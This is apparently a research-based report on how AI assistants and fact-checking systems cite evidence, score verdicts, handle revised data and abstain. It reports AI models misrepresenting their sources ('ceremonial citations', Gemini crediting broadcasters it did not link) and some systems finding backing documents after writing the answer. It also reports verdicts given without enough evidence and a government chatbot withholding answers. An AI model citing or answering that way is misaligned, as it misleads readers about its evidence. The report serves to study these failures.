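### Links that open but do not support the answer

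One of the largest studies of citations in news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025.

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
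|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, compared with 20% for significant inaccuracies. The 31% includes answers with no sources at all, so it is not the rate of false citations. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited information to a broadcaster but linked to a different source or to none. The other assistants each did this in at most 4% of their answers. The prompts had asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and the BBC and EBU suspect that Gemini complied only in its wording. People who don't make that request may see less of this problem.

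The other assistants also cited pages that did not support their answers. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, neither of the cited sources contained many of the figures in the answer. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT in an answer about renaming the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three of them. One of the others was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called such references "ceremonial citations".

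The journalists who marked the answers work for organisations that want more control over how AI companies use their reporting, which might have made them strict. But they were also well placed to notice when an assistant misrepresented their own articles. The assistants were already improving, since the share of answers in which the BBC found significant problems had fallen from 51% in its first study to 37%. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the full study in 2026.

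A newer test of six chatbots on news questions, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), found that the more accurate chatbots did not necessarily cite sources more often. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest rate of the six, and was right 93.7% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that citation frequency does not predict accuracy, but six chatbots are too few to establish this, because only a near-perfect match between the rankings for citation frequency and accuracy would have been statistically significant. GPT-5's results do show that frequent citations do not guarantee accurate answers.

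*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the answer. One model invented many of its references, but nearly all the references from the other models were real. A check that tested only whether references existed would have passed all 4,649 real citations, but a language model acting as judge found that 37.4% fully supported the statement, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second judge put the unsupported share at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

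### Evidence that does not settle the claim

Before the US election of November 2020, Representative Morgan Griffith said that the United States had reduced greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes the evidence that annotators collected for this claim. Emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The annotators chose the label for conflicting evidence and cherry-picking. That label is debatable, because a 12% fall over ten years outweighs a 3.4% rise in one. But a system that cited only the 2007 and 2017 figures would have perfect citation precision and recall while leaving out the evidence against the claim.

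In the EBU study, Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the site, he had not. Perplexity may have been right that the site didn't mention a salute, but its conclusion doesn't follow from that.

In AVeriTeC, one annotator collected evidence and chose a verdict, then a second chose a verdict independently after seeing only the claim and the evidence. If the two disagreed, two more people repeated the process, and the claim was discarded if they disagreed as well. Between 20% and 28% of claims needed the second round, depending on the part of the dataset. Evidence can evidently look sufficient to someone who has just read the fact-check but not to someone who hasn't. A newsroom could test a machine-written verdict the same way by showing only the claim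 and the evidence to a colleague or another model.

Automated systems often give a definite verdict when the evidence is insufficient. After the AVeriTeC contests of 2024 and 2025, evaluators, mostly from the competing teams, read samples of the evidence the systems had found and chose their own verdicts. Where the evaluators answered "not enough information", the systems had still answered "supported" or "refuted" 72% of the time in 2024 and 70% in 2025 (Schlichtkrull and colleagues; Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). The samples were small, and newer models can do better, as GPT-5 mini did in ClaimDB.

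### Sources added after the verdict

Most systems in the 2024 contest wrote their answers from documents they had retrieved. Some had a language model write the answer first and then looked for a "backing document" to match it. The organisers read 20 answers from each of the four best systems, choosing answers that an automatic checker had not confirmed as supported. The documents supported all 20 answers from the winner, which had copied them from the documents, and 19, 17 and 12 answers from the other three systems. Readers can't tell from this check whether a system found a document before or after writing the answer, because a document found afterwards may match the answer perfectly.

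If the page does settle the claim, the reader loses nothing when the system adds it after reaching a verdict. But a system searching for support for a fixed verdict may pass over pages that contradict it. A model that had already labelled Griffith's claim as supported could search for falling emissions, find the figures for 2007 and 2017, and stop searching.

Developers can test whether a verdict depends on the evidence by changing the evidence and running the system again. If they replace 5.3% with 8.5% in the February release, a system that works from its sources should change its verdict from "refuted" to "supported", since 8.5 is more than twice 4.1. If the verdict stays the same, the system didn't base it on that figure. Readers can't easily run this test, but they could learn something from a log that lists the searches in order and includes the pages the system read but didn't use.

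### Scoring the verdict and the evidence together

In the AVeriTeC contests, a system earns credit for a claim only if its verdict is correct and its evidence is good enough. For $N$ claims, the score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\text{verdict}_i\text{ is correct}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{evidence}_i\text{ passes the cutoff}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. A system with 70 correct verdicts on 100 claims, 45 of them with adequate evidence, would score 45%.

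The organisers judge a system's evidence by comparing it with the questions and answers that human annotators collected for the same claim. In 2024 they used METEOR, a measure of word overlap. A program paired the system's questions and answers with the annotators' to get the highest total overlap, then averaged the overlap over the annotators' set. The evidence passed if the average was at least 0.25.

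Word overlap is a poor measure of evidence. "Emissions were 7,472 million tonnes in 2017" shares almost every word with the correct sentence, which gives 6,472 million tonnes. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a real case in which a system's numbers contradicted the reference but its evidence scored highly. They also had people rate how much of the reference evidence each system covered, and these ratings had almost no correlation (0.005) with the automatic scores. Submitting two extra copies of each question slightly raised the baseline system's score.

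For the 2025 contest, Akhtar and colleagues switched to Ev2R, which uses a language model to split both sets of evidence into atomic facts and compare them. It computes

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{reference facts that the system's evidence supports}}{\text{all reference facts}}$$

Ev2R recall measures agreement with evidence that people chose beforehand, which citation recall does not. Ev2R also computes precision, the share of the system's facts that the reference evidence supports, but the organisers ignored it so that systems wouldn't lose marks for including useful background. Evidence passed if its recall was above 0.5. The correlation with people's ratings of coverage rose to 0.40, a large improvement but still modest.

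The winning score fell from 63% in 2024 to 33.17% in 2025. Too much else changed for the two numbers to be comparable.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% |
| Measure of evidence | METEOR, at least 0.25 | Ev2R recall, above 0.5 |
| Models allowed | Any, including GPT-4o | Models with downloadable weights only |
| Hardware | No set limit | One graphics processor with 23 GB of memory |
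| Time per claim | No set limit | One minute on average |
| Evidence available | Supplied store of web pages, or a search engine | Supplied store only |
| Test claims | About 2,200, up to August 2023 | 1,000, from 2024 |

The limits on models probably explain only part of the fall. CTU AIC, a team from the Czech Technical University, scored 50% in 2024 with a system that used GPT-4o. In 2025 it won with Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model. When the organisers put GPT-4o into the winning system, its score dropped to 26.9%. This suggests that the new measure and the new claims account for much of the difference. It doesn't show that the smaller model is better, because the organisers had not adapted the system to GPT-4o. The 2024 scores may also have been too high, because the supplied web pages included published fact-checks of some of the test claims.

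Both measures can penalise good evidence that differs from the reference set. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of a claim comparing South Africa's alcohol consumption with other countries'. One checker might find that the country ranked ninth of 53 African countries in 2016, while another might compare its average of 7.1 litres per person with other countries' figures. They present this as a fault of word overlap, but recall under Ev2R has the same weakness. If the reference set contains only the ranking and the system returns only the figures in litres, its recall is 0 and a correct verdict gets no credit.

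The human ratings suggest that this could matter. Evaluators in 2025 considered almost 80% of the systems' evidence mostly or very relevant to the claim, yet about 18% covered none of the reference evidence. One piece of evidence led to the right verdict by a different route but got a low automatic score. Systems did especially badly on numerical claims, averaging 16%, compared with 30% on claims about events. The organisers think the new measure contributed to that gap. A checker can also often choose between several equally good figures for a numerical claim.

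The cutoff can also be too lenient. If the three answers about Griffith's claim count as one fact each, a system that finds only the figures for 2007 and 2017 has a recall of 2/3 and passes. If it then guesses the label for cherry-picking, it gets full credit without the 2018 figure that justifies the label. A fairer test would have someone who hasn't seen the reference set judge which verdict the system's evidence supports, as AVeriTeC's own annotators did, but that takes far more work than automatic scoring.

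### What readers do with the evidence

Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click the links to sources, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Sources can still protect the rest if someone who does check them reports the mistakes, as Theologitis and Suciu did with Thucy's query about downtown Seattle.

Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, watched 22 people check an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. The researchers wrote the article to include three true claims, two misleading ones and one that could not be decided from the data. A browser extension offered participants an automatic verdict with its steps and code, a chatbot, a searchable table and a tool for drawing charts, which they could combine as they liked.

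Participants drew charts for 67% of the claims they investigated, often to check an automatic verdict, and used charts more than any other tool. For 79 verdicts on the planted claims, the researchers could compare the automatic answer, the participant's answer and the correct one.

| Planted claims | Automatic verdict correct | Participant correct |
|---|---|---|
| True | 44 of 45 | 42 of 45 |
| Misleading | 12 of 29 | 15 of 29 |
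| Undecidable | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All | 71% | 76% |

Participants were good at confirming a true number but caught only about half of the misleading claims. Most of the mistakes came from a claim that audiences everywhere prefer serious storytelling because dramas have the highest average rating. The statistic was correct, so anyone who checked only the average would have found it accurate. Even so, participants rated their certainty at 6.35 out of 7 on average.

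The study had no comparison group without the tools, so it can't show whether seeing the evidence made people more accurate. Some participants may have copied the automatic tool's mistakes. The participants also had university degrees and a lot of experience with charts, so ordinary readers would probably find the task harder.

Seeing a tool's steps affected how much participants trusted it. One preferred the automatic check because it showed its steps, and another read the chatbot's code to see how it had reached its answer. A third lost confidence when two AI tools gave different correlations for the same data. These reactions are sensible, but trust doesn't guarantee accuracy. Thinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which only one of five kinds of explanation improved people's performance, and only slightly.

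### SQL, plain language and saved copies

No published study appears to have tested whether SQL queries help readers who can't read them. The participant who found charts "too much of a mental task" avoided the chart tool and had to rely on the AI tools, which the researchers say such participants trusted less. A reader faced with a query may likewise ignore it and accept the verdict, or may assume the verdict is rigorous because it comes with code.

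Queries are more useful to people who understand the data. Thinh and colleagues describe an earlier system, Scrutinizer, that suggests pieces of SQL for experts to confirm or correct, and that cut the time they needed for checking by more than half. For everyone else, a system could translate the query into plain language, as in this example for the unemployment claim:

| Part of the query | What the reader sees |
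|---|---|
| `FROM labour_monthly` | Source: the statistics office's monthly labour table |
| `measure = 'UR'` | Measure: unemployment rate |
| `age = 'A16'` | People included: aged 16 and over |
| No condition on age | People included: no age group selected, so results for different groups may be mixed |

With the last line, a reader who knows no SQL could notice the error that would include the youth rate in the comparison. An ordinary program should produce these lines from the query and the statistics office's list of codes. If the language model writes them, its explanation may repeat any mistake it has made about what a code means. The system should also show the rows the query returned and the calculation. A chart of the monthly rate would help readers see whether it had doubled, especially if they could change the dates.

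A saved copy of the data lets a reader repeat the query on the same data the system used, and a saved web page lets a reader look for the quoted sentence even if the publisher has since removed it. Neither helps much unless the system identifies the relevant row or passage. Copies of paywalled articles may raise copyright problems, so a short quotation with its date is sometimes the most that a system can show.

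In interviews for *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein found that professional fact-checkers similarly need explanations that trace the reasoning, point to specific evidence, and make uncertainty and gaps in the information clear. Akhtar and colleagues cite the same interviews as evidence that cost is a major factor in whether fact-checkers adopt a tool. This was one reason they limited the 2025 contest to systems that run on a single graphics processor.

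## What if the evidence is missing, revised or disputed?

Source lists, readable queries and saved copies help only if somebody has recorded the fact in question. Politicians often talk about things that nobody has recorded or could record. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of claim | Example | Why sources leave it open | What a system can still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | "This tax cut will create a million jobs" | It hasn't happened yet | What published forecasts expect |
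| Motive | "She voted no to please her donors" | Only she knows her reasons | The vote, the donations and what she said at the time |
| Value judgement | "This is a heartless budget" | The answer depends on the listener's values | Any figures the speaker gives |
| Cause | "My policing plan cut burglary by a fifth" | Crime records don't show what would have happened without the plan | Whether burglary fell by a fifth |
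| Private conduct | "He promised the contract to a friend" | The conversation left no public record | Documents and named witnesses |
| Breaking event | "Police have just shot a protester" | Early reports are few and often wrong | Who has confirmed what so far |
| Poorly documented place | "The village council closed the only clinic" | The minutes may exist only on paper, or in a language with little text online | Whether a regional register lists the clinic |

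Value judgements are excluded before the search because they are opinions. Some causal claims can be tested, for example if researchers have compared towns that adopted the policing plan with similar towns that did not. Predictions need care even after the outcome is known. In *The Preliminary Benchmark Revision Estimate*, the economist Guy Berger (2026) wrote that a coming revision to US jobs figures was more likely to be positive than negative. The revision was negative, but that doesn't refute him, because he had said only that a positive one was more likely. A checker would need many of his forecasts to judge whether his probabilities are accurate.

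These gaps also last for different lengths of time. Reporters may establish the facts of a breaking story by evening, and a prediction can often be checked on a known date, but a motive may never be known. So a verdict of "not enough information" is more useful to readers if it comes with the reason the evidence is missing.

### Search brings more answers and more errors

A system that searches for missing evidence will usually find something, and may treat it as an answer. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had two language models write 92 news stories with deliberate errors, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts. The researchers split the stories into atomic claims by hand and checked each one themselves. GPT-4o then judged the 697 claims from its own stories (532 false and 165 true), once from memory and once with the top five Google results for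 each claim.

| GPT-4o's answer | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 349 | 493 |
| Wrong | 33 | 92 |
| No verdict | 315 | 112 |

With search, GPT-4o gave 203 more verdicts. Right verdicts rose by 144 and wrong ones by 59, so the share of its verdicts that were right fell from 91% to 84%.

All of the improvement came from the false claims. On the true ones, right verdicts fell from 143 to 112 and wrong verdicts rose from 4 to 24. Political speech probably contains a larger share of true claims than these stories did. If half of the claims had been true and GPT-4o had made errors at the same rates, search would have added about 7 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones per 100 claims.

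Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to faulty reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. Google returned no results for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them and was right 64 times. The researchers suspect that the lack of results led GPT-4o to guess "false", which is usually right when three-quarters of the claims are false.

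Finding nothing in a search is sometimes evidence that a claim is false. If a volcano had erupted in Massachusetts, thousands of pages would report it, so their absence refutes the story. Another of the claims was that the town of Watertown, Massachusetts, would hold a free rave in a particular park. Such an event might leave no trace online even if it took place. When GPT-4o answered from memory, it failed to give a correct verdict with sound reasoning on 80% of the claims from local stories and 39% of those from national ones. Newer models store more information and search better, but data voids still affect local claims, which are also the least likely to have a published fact-check.

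### When the official figure changes

Evidence can also change after a system has used it. Suppose that in mid-January 2026 a US senator says, "The economy added more than half a million jobs last year." *The Employment Situation* (2026), the monthly jobs report of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), supported the claim in its edition for December 2025, published on 9 January, which put the year's gain at 584,000 jobs. The next edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on 11 February, lowered the gain to 181,000, which refuted the claim.

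The first figure was an estimate from a survey. According to the BLS economists Manning and Mance, in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*, the survey covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. BLS revises each month's estimate twice as late replies arrive. Once a year it also compares the survey with a nearly complete count of jobs, which comes mostly from the unemployment insurance records that employers file with their states. As Baker (2026) explains in *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*, the survey misses jobs lost at firms that closed and stopped replying, as well as jobs at firms too new to be in the sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates the correction for March of each year as

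$$\text{benchmark revision}=\text{near-complete count}-\text{survey estimate}$$

and then adjusts the other months to fit. Some claims survive such a revision and others don't.

| Claim | Data of 9 January 2026 | Data of 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The US added over 500,000 jobs in 2025 | Supported (584,000) | Refuted (181,000) |
| Employment rose in January 2025 | Supported (+111,000) | Refuted (−48,000) |
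| The US added fewer jobs in 2025 than in 2024 | Supported (584,000 against 2.0 million) | Supported (181,000 against 1.46 million) |

The revised figure for 2024 comes from the National Association of Home Builders (2026), which also calls 2025 the weakest non-recession year for job growth since 2003. A system could have anticipated the trouble with the second claim, because BLS treats a monthly change as statistically significant only if it exceeds a threshold, about 136,000 in the January report and 122,000 in the February one. Neither +111,000 nor −48,000 is large enough, so "little changed" would have been a sound answer both times.

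Revisions also produce several numbers that are easy to confuse.

| Size of the cut | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 403,000 | Growth in jobs during 2025 |
| 862,000 | Number of jobs in March 2025, not seasonally adjusted |
| 898,000 | Number of jobs in March 2025, seasonally adjusted |
| 911,000 | Preliminary estimate of the 862,000, from September 2025 |
| 1,029,000 | Number of jobs in December 2025, seasonally adjusted |

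The Washington Examiner's headline *Payroll jobs number revised down by over a million for 2025* uses the last of these. Of the jobs revised away, 626,000 had already been overcounted when the year began, but a reader could easily take the headline to mean that the economy created a million fewer jobs in 2025 than BLS had reported.

Preliminary estimates can differ substantially from final figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Benchmark Revisions* (2025) reports that BLS first expected to cut the March 2024 figure by 818,000 jobs but eventually cut it by 598,000. The estimate of 911,000 for the following year, from *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025), was closer to the final cut. The 2026 edition gives a cut of only 79,000 for March 2026. BLS will publish the final revision in February 2027, and Berger expects it to change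 the monthly figures from April 2025 onwards fairly evenly. If the final cut is also 79,000, nine-twelfths of it, or about 59,000, would fall in 2025 and reduce that year's gain from 181,000 to roughly 122,000. The senator's claim would still be refuted, but a verdict that quoted 181,000 would be out of date.

### What a verdict should record

A link to "the latest jobs report" will lead to a different document every month. The verdict should identify the release, its date and the version of the data, as in these two records for the senator's claim:

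| | First check | Second check |
|---|---|---|
| Release | USDL-26-0020 | USDL-26-0169 |
| Published | 9 January 2026 | 11 February 2026 |
| Version | March 2024 benchmark, seasonally adjusted | March 2025 benchmark, seasonally adjusted |
| Change in jobs, 2025 | +584,000 | +181,000 |
| Verdict | Supported | Refuted |

The system should store the date of the claim too. In January the senator was relying on the best figures available, so a verdict of "refuted" a month later would be unfair. A fairer verdict would be "supported by the figures available when the senator spoke, but not by the revised ones". If the senator repeated the claim in March, the verdict would simply be "refuted".

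BLS makes this possible by publishing its earlier estimates, which economists call vintages. The Congressional Research Service (2024) used them to compare the survey's original job counts for 2019 and early 2020 with the revised ones. A system can use them to look up the official figure on the day of a speech. Developers who test a system on old claims also need vintages to avoid temporal leakage, in which the system uses information published after the claim was made.

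### When the government is a party to the dispute

The president can dismiss the head of the agency that compiles the jobs figures, which measure the economy under his own administration. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025 after a monthly report revised earlier job gains downwards. He accused her of faking the figures but gave no evidence.

Official records also became harder to find that year. In late January and February, federal agencies took down thousands of web pages and some datasets, many of them to comply with the new president's orders on gender and diversity. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency, removed material including data from its survey of teenagers' health. A federal judge soon ordered health agencies to restore pages that doctors used, and archivists at universities and elsewhere saved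 copies of many datasets. Without such a copy, readers could no longer check a verdict that relied on a removed page.

That autumn's government shutdown left a permanent gap in the data. BLS did not conduct its household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, for October 2025. It therefore published no household estimates for the fourth quarter, and its annual averages for 2025 cover 11 months. The rate was 4.4% in September and 4.5% in November on the revised figures. A system asked for the October rate should abstain because nobody measured it, though a model could easily fill in a number between those two. The payroll survey did produce an October figure, so claims about the number of jobs that month can still be checked.

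One reason to use official statistics anyway is that their methods are published. BLS announces its release dates in advance, describes how it calculates each figure, and prints its old and new estimates side by side. The benchmark also checks the survey against state insurance records, so anyone who inflated the monthly estimates would have to alter those records too, or the discrepancy would show up at the next benchmark.

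Professional independence is harder to verify than a published method, but the February 2026 release provides some evidence of it. Six months after the dismissal, BLS cut its estimate of job growth in the president's first year back in office by more than two-thirds. An agency that had begun shaping its figures to please him would be unlikely to do that. BLS has also continued its monthly reports, and the 6 November edition of *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a gain of 165,000 jobs in October and an unemployment rate of 4.1%.

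There are still reasons not to rely on official statistics alone. Political pressure may affect decisions that are less visible than a headline figure, such as which surveys to fund or which tables to stop publishing. Manning and Mance report that fewer businesses now answer the payroll survey. The benchmark revision for March 2025 was 0.5% of all jobs, compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. Governments also don't measure everything their critics ask about.

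A government record can settle a dispute about the government if the agency followed a method it published beforehand and someone else holds data that would expose a false figure. A record that counts against the people who control the agency deserves extra trust, since they had no reason to invent it. An official's account of his own motives usually meets none of these conditions. It is evidence of what he says his motives were, so a system should attribute it to him.

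### America.gov

On 29 September 2026, the Trump administration launched an AI search tool on America.gov. It runs on Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok and bases its answers on official government sources, so it is a form of curated retrieval. Users soon asked it about the president's statements. The answers in the table come from Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026) and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

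| Trump's claim | America.gov's answer |
|---|---|
| Grocery prices have come "way down" since Biden was president | BLS grocery prices have not fallen sharply since January 2025 |
| The US had its "worst inflation" ever under Biden | BLS data do not show record inflation in 2021–2025 |
| "Tens of thousands" of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden | There were 139 Chapter 12 farm bankruptcies in 2023 |
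| Americans pay the world's lowest prices for prescription drugs | Official US data do not show this |

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found that the answers generally relied on government records even when these contradicted the administration. Some of the answers are weaker than they look. The bankruptcy figure covers only one year out of four and only Chapter 12, the section of bankruptcy law for family farmers and fishermen. It is so far below "tens of thousands" that the claim is almost certainly false, but a complete answer would give all four years and mention farmers who filed under other chapters. "Official data do not show this" is ambiguous, because it could mean that the data contradict the claim or that they don't cover it.

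The tool did not answer consistently. Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, reports that it began refusing "political questions" while Trump was still speaking at the launch. According to Legum, it refused the grocery question that afternoon but was answering such questions again by evening. Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, reports that the next morning it refused to tell her who had won the 2020 election but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By late afternoon it was answering her too.

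These refusals were not abstentions. Federal records show that Biden won 306 electoral votes, so America.gov had the evidence and withheld the answer.

The evidence does not establish whether the White House ordered the refusals. The headline of Weissert's article says it did, and Legum writes that the administration censored the tool, but the only evidence they offer is the timing. There are other possible explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is near the limit of what a model treats as too political, chance can determine whether the model answers or refuses. Gemini and Grok may also treat such questions differently, and the site reuses some answers for up to two hours. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and the agency that Lotz asked about the tool's guardrails did not immediately respond. A fact-checking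 system given the claim "the White House made the chatbot stop answering" should reply "not enough information". The instructions given to the models would help settle the question, but they are not public.

In September 2026, federal records still contradicted the president's claims on several subjects, and the government's software could find those records. But whoever runs a tool like this can change its answers without changing the data. A verdict that cites the BLS table directly remains checkable even if the tool stops answering the same question the next day.

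### When to abstain

Deciding whether to publish a verdict means weighing the good that a right one would do against the harm of a wrong one. Let $b$ be the benefit of a right verdict and $c$ the cost of a wrong one, both compared with saying nothing. If the verdict has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected value is $pb-(1-p)c$. Abstaining has a value of zero, so the verdict is worth giving only if

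$$pb-(1-p)c>0,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad p>\frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever its verdict is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong verdict does three times as much harm, the verdict should have more than a 75% chance of being right. For a claim on election morning that a polling station has closed, a developer might judge the harm to be nine times the benefit and require 90%. The threshold could be much lower for a private note to a journalist who will check it anyway.

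As an example, we can apply the rule to Yao and colleagues' results, with $b=1$ and $c=3$, by separating the verdicts GPT-4o gave with search into "false" and "true" verdicts.

| Verdict | Right | Wrong | Share right | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | 381 | 24 | 94% | 381 − 72 = 309 |
| "True" | 112 | 68 | 62% | 112 − 204 = −92 |
| All | 493 | 92 | 84% | 493 − 276 = 217 |

The threshold of 75% has to apply to each kind of verdict separately. The overall rate of 84% is above it, yet publishing everything would be worse than not searching at all, since the verdicts from memory have a total value of 250 (349 − 3 × 33). Publishing the "false" verdicts and abstaining on the rest raises the value to 309. Ideally, the threshold would also apply to each kind of claim, because a system that reads official tables well may still judge local events poorly.

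The mix of true and false claims also matters. If half of the claims had been true and GPT-4o's error rates had stayed the same, about 83% of its "false" verdicts and 84% of its "true" ones would have been right, and both kinds would pass. Developers need to measure $p$ on claims like those the system will face. A model's stated confidence of 80% is useful only if about 80% of its past verdicts at that level were right.

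A verdict with a high $p$ is still uncheckable if it has no source. When Google returned nothing, GPT-4o was right in 64 of the 74 verdicts it gave, or 86%. That is above the 75% threshold, but a reader would have no source to open. A system meant to give checkable verdicts should abstain in such cases too, and state what evidence is missing and when it might be published. For example, it could state that the next revision to the number of jobs added in 2025 is due in February 2027, and that no unemployment rate will ever be published for October 2025.

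## Do sourced verdicts work as automatic replies to misinformation?

A verdict posted under a misleading claim reaches people who would never visit a fact-checking site, but so does any mistake in it. On X, formerly Twitter, a chatbot can post its verdict within a minute, before any person has read it. Three kinds of automatic reply are in use.

| Form | Who starts the check | Sources shown | Who approves the reply |
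|---|---|---|---|
| Grok or Perplexity on X | A user who tags the chatbot under a post | Whatever the model includes, often none | Nobody |
| AI-written Community Notes | Users who request a note or question a post | Links in the note | Volunteers with differing views |
| Fact-checkers' own chatbots | A reader who sends a question or forwards a message | The organisation's articles | Journalists approve the articles, but usually not the reply |

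Fact-checkers' chatbots are the simplest of the three. Snopes's FactBot uses the site's archive to answer questions, and the Spanish organisation Maldita.es runs a WhatsApp chatbot that compares forwarded messages with its published fact-checks. Their main risk is a bad match, such as answering a question about this year's flood with an article about last year's. The large field studies are about X, where requests, replies and notes are public.

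### Grok and Perplexity under posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, collected nearly 1.7 million English-language requests for fact-checks that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Most were about politics, economics and current events. On a set of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check? True!*, cite a revised version of the study. In it, Grok-3's ratings of 188 posts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

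These rates don't measure accuracy, because if professional fact-checkers agree on only about six posts in ten, even a perfect system would often disagree with one of them. The two chatbots agreed on 52.6% of the posts both rated. On 13.6%, one called the post true and the other called it false, so some users received a confident answer that the other chatbot would have contradicted.

Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. The researchers note that earlier studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same difference, so it is not by itself evidence of bias.

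Most of Grok's replies don't give readers a source they can open, which is the first requirement for a checkable verdict. Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 and had a language model classify Grok's answers. It found that 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Citation audits have found that many links don't support the answer, so the share of replies with adequate evidence is probably lower than 30%.

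Grok replies quickly, but few people see its answers. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025, of which 17.8% were requests to verify something. The median reply time was 59 seconds, and the median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. Although anyone can read Grok's replies, in practice they are mostly private answers to the person who asked.

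Breaking news is particularly difficult to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) looked at a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking organisation. Grok sometimes missed manipulated images, but at other times answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers. In 2025, BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, found its own work among chatbots' sources but still advised readers not to trust them as fact-checkers.

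### Community Notes written by AI

Community Notes are short corrections, usually with links, that X displays beneath a post once enough volunteers have rated them helpful. X has allowed AI programs to write them since September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for SpaceXAI, which runs X, describe the process in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

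1. Users request a note on a post, or show doubt in another way, for example by asking Grok whether it is true. X gathers these posts into feeds for AI writers.
2. An AI writer searches for evidence and either drafts a note or declines to write one.
3. Volunteers rate the note, which carries a label saying that AI wrote it.
4. An algorithm displays the note if people who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. In practice this takes at least ten ratings.

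X also lets AI writers submit more notes if people approve of their work. A writer can submit 50 notes a day if its rate of helpful notes minus its rate of unhelpful ones reaches 10%, and 500 a day if it reaches 20%. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies a variant called collaborative notes, in which people's ratings and feedback guide the AI's draft.

Two independent evaluations seem to disagree about whether AI notes do better than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers all AI notes from the first seven months. From November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker (2026) tested only an AI writer they had built, as reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*.

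| | R Street Institute | Li and Bakker |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 31,464, from 24 writers | 1,614, from one writer |
| Human notes for comparison | All notes by people | 1,332 notes on the same posts |
| AI notes rated helpful enough to display | 18.0% | 13.1% |
| Human notes rated helpful enough to display | 8.9% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. People can write notes on any post, but AI writers work on posts that several users have already questioned, where volunteers are more likely to want a note. When Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, the AI notes tended to arrive later and so collected fewer ratings, a median of 22 against 51 for the human notes. When they used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, but the difference in how many would have qualified for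 display was not statistically significant.

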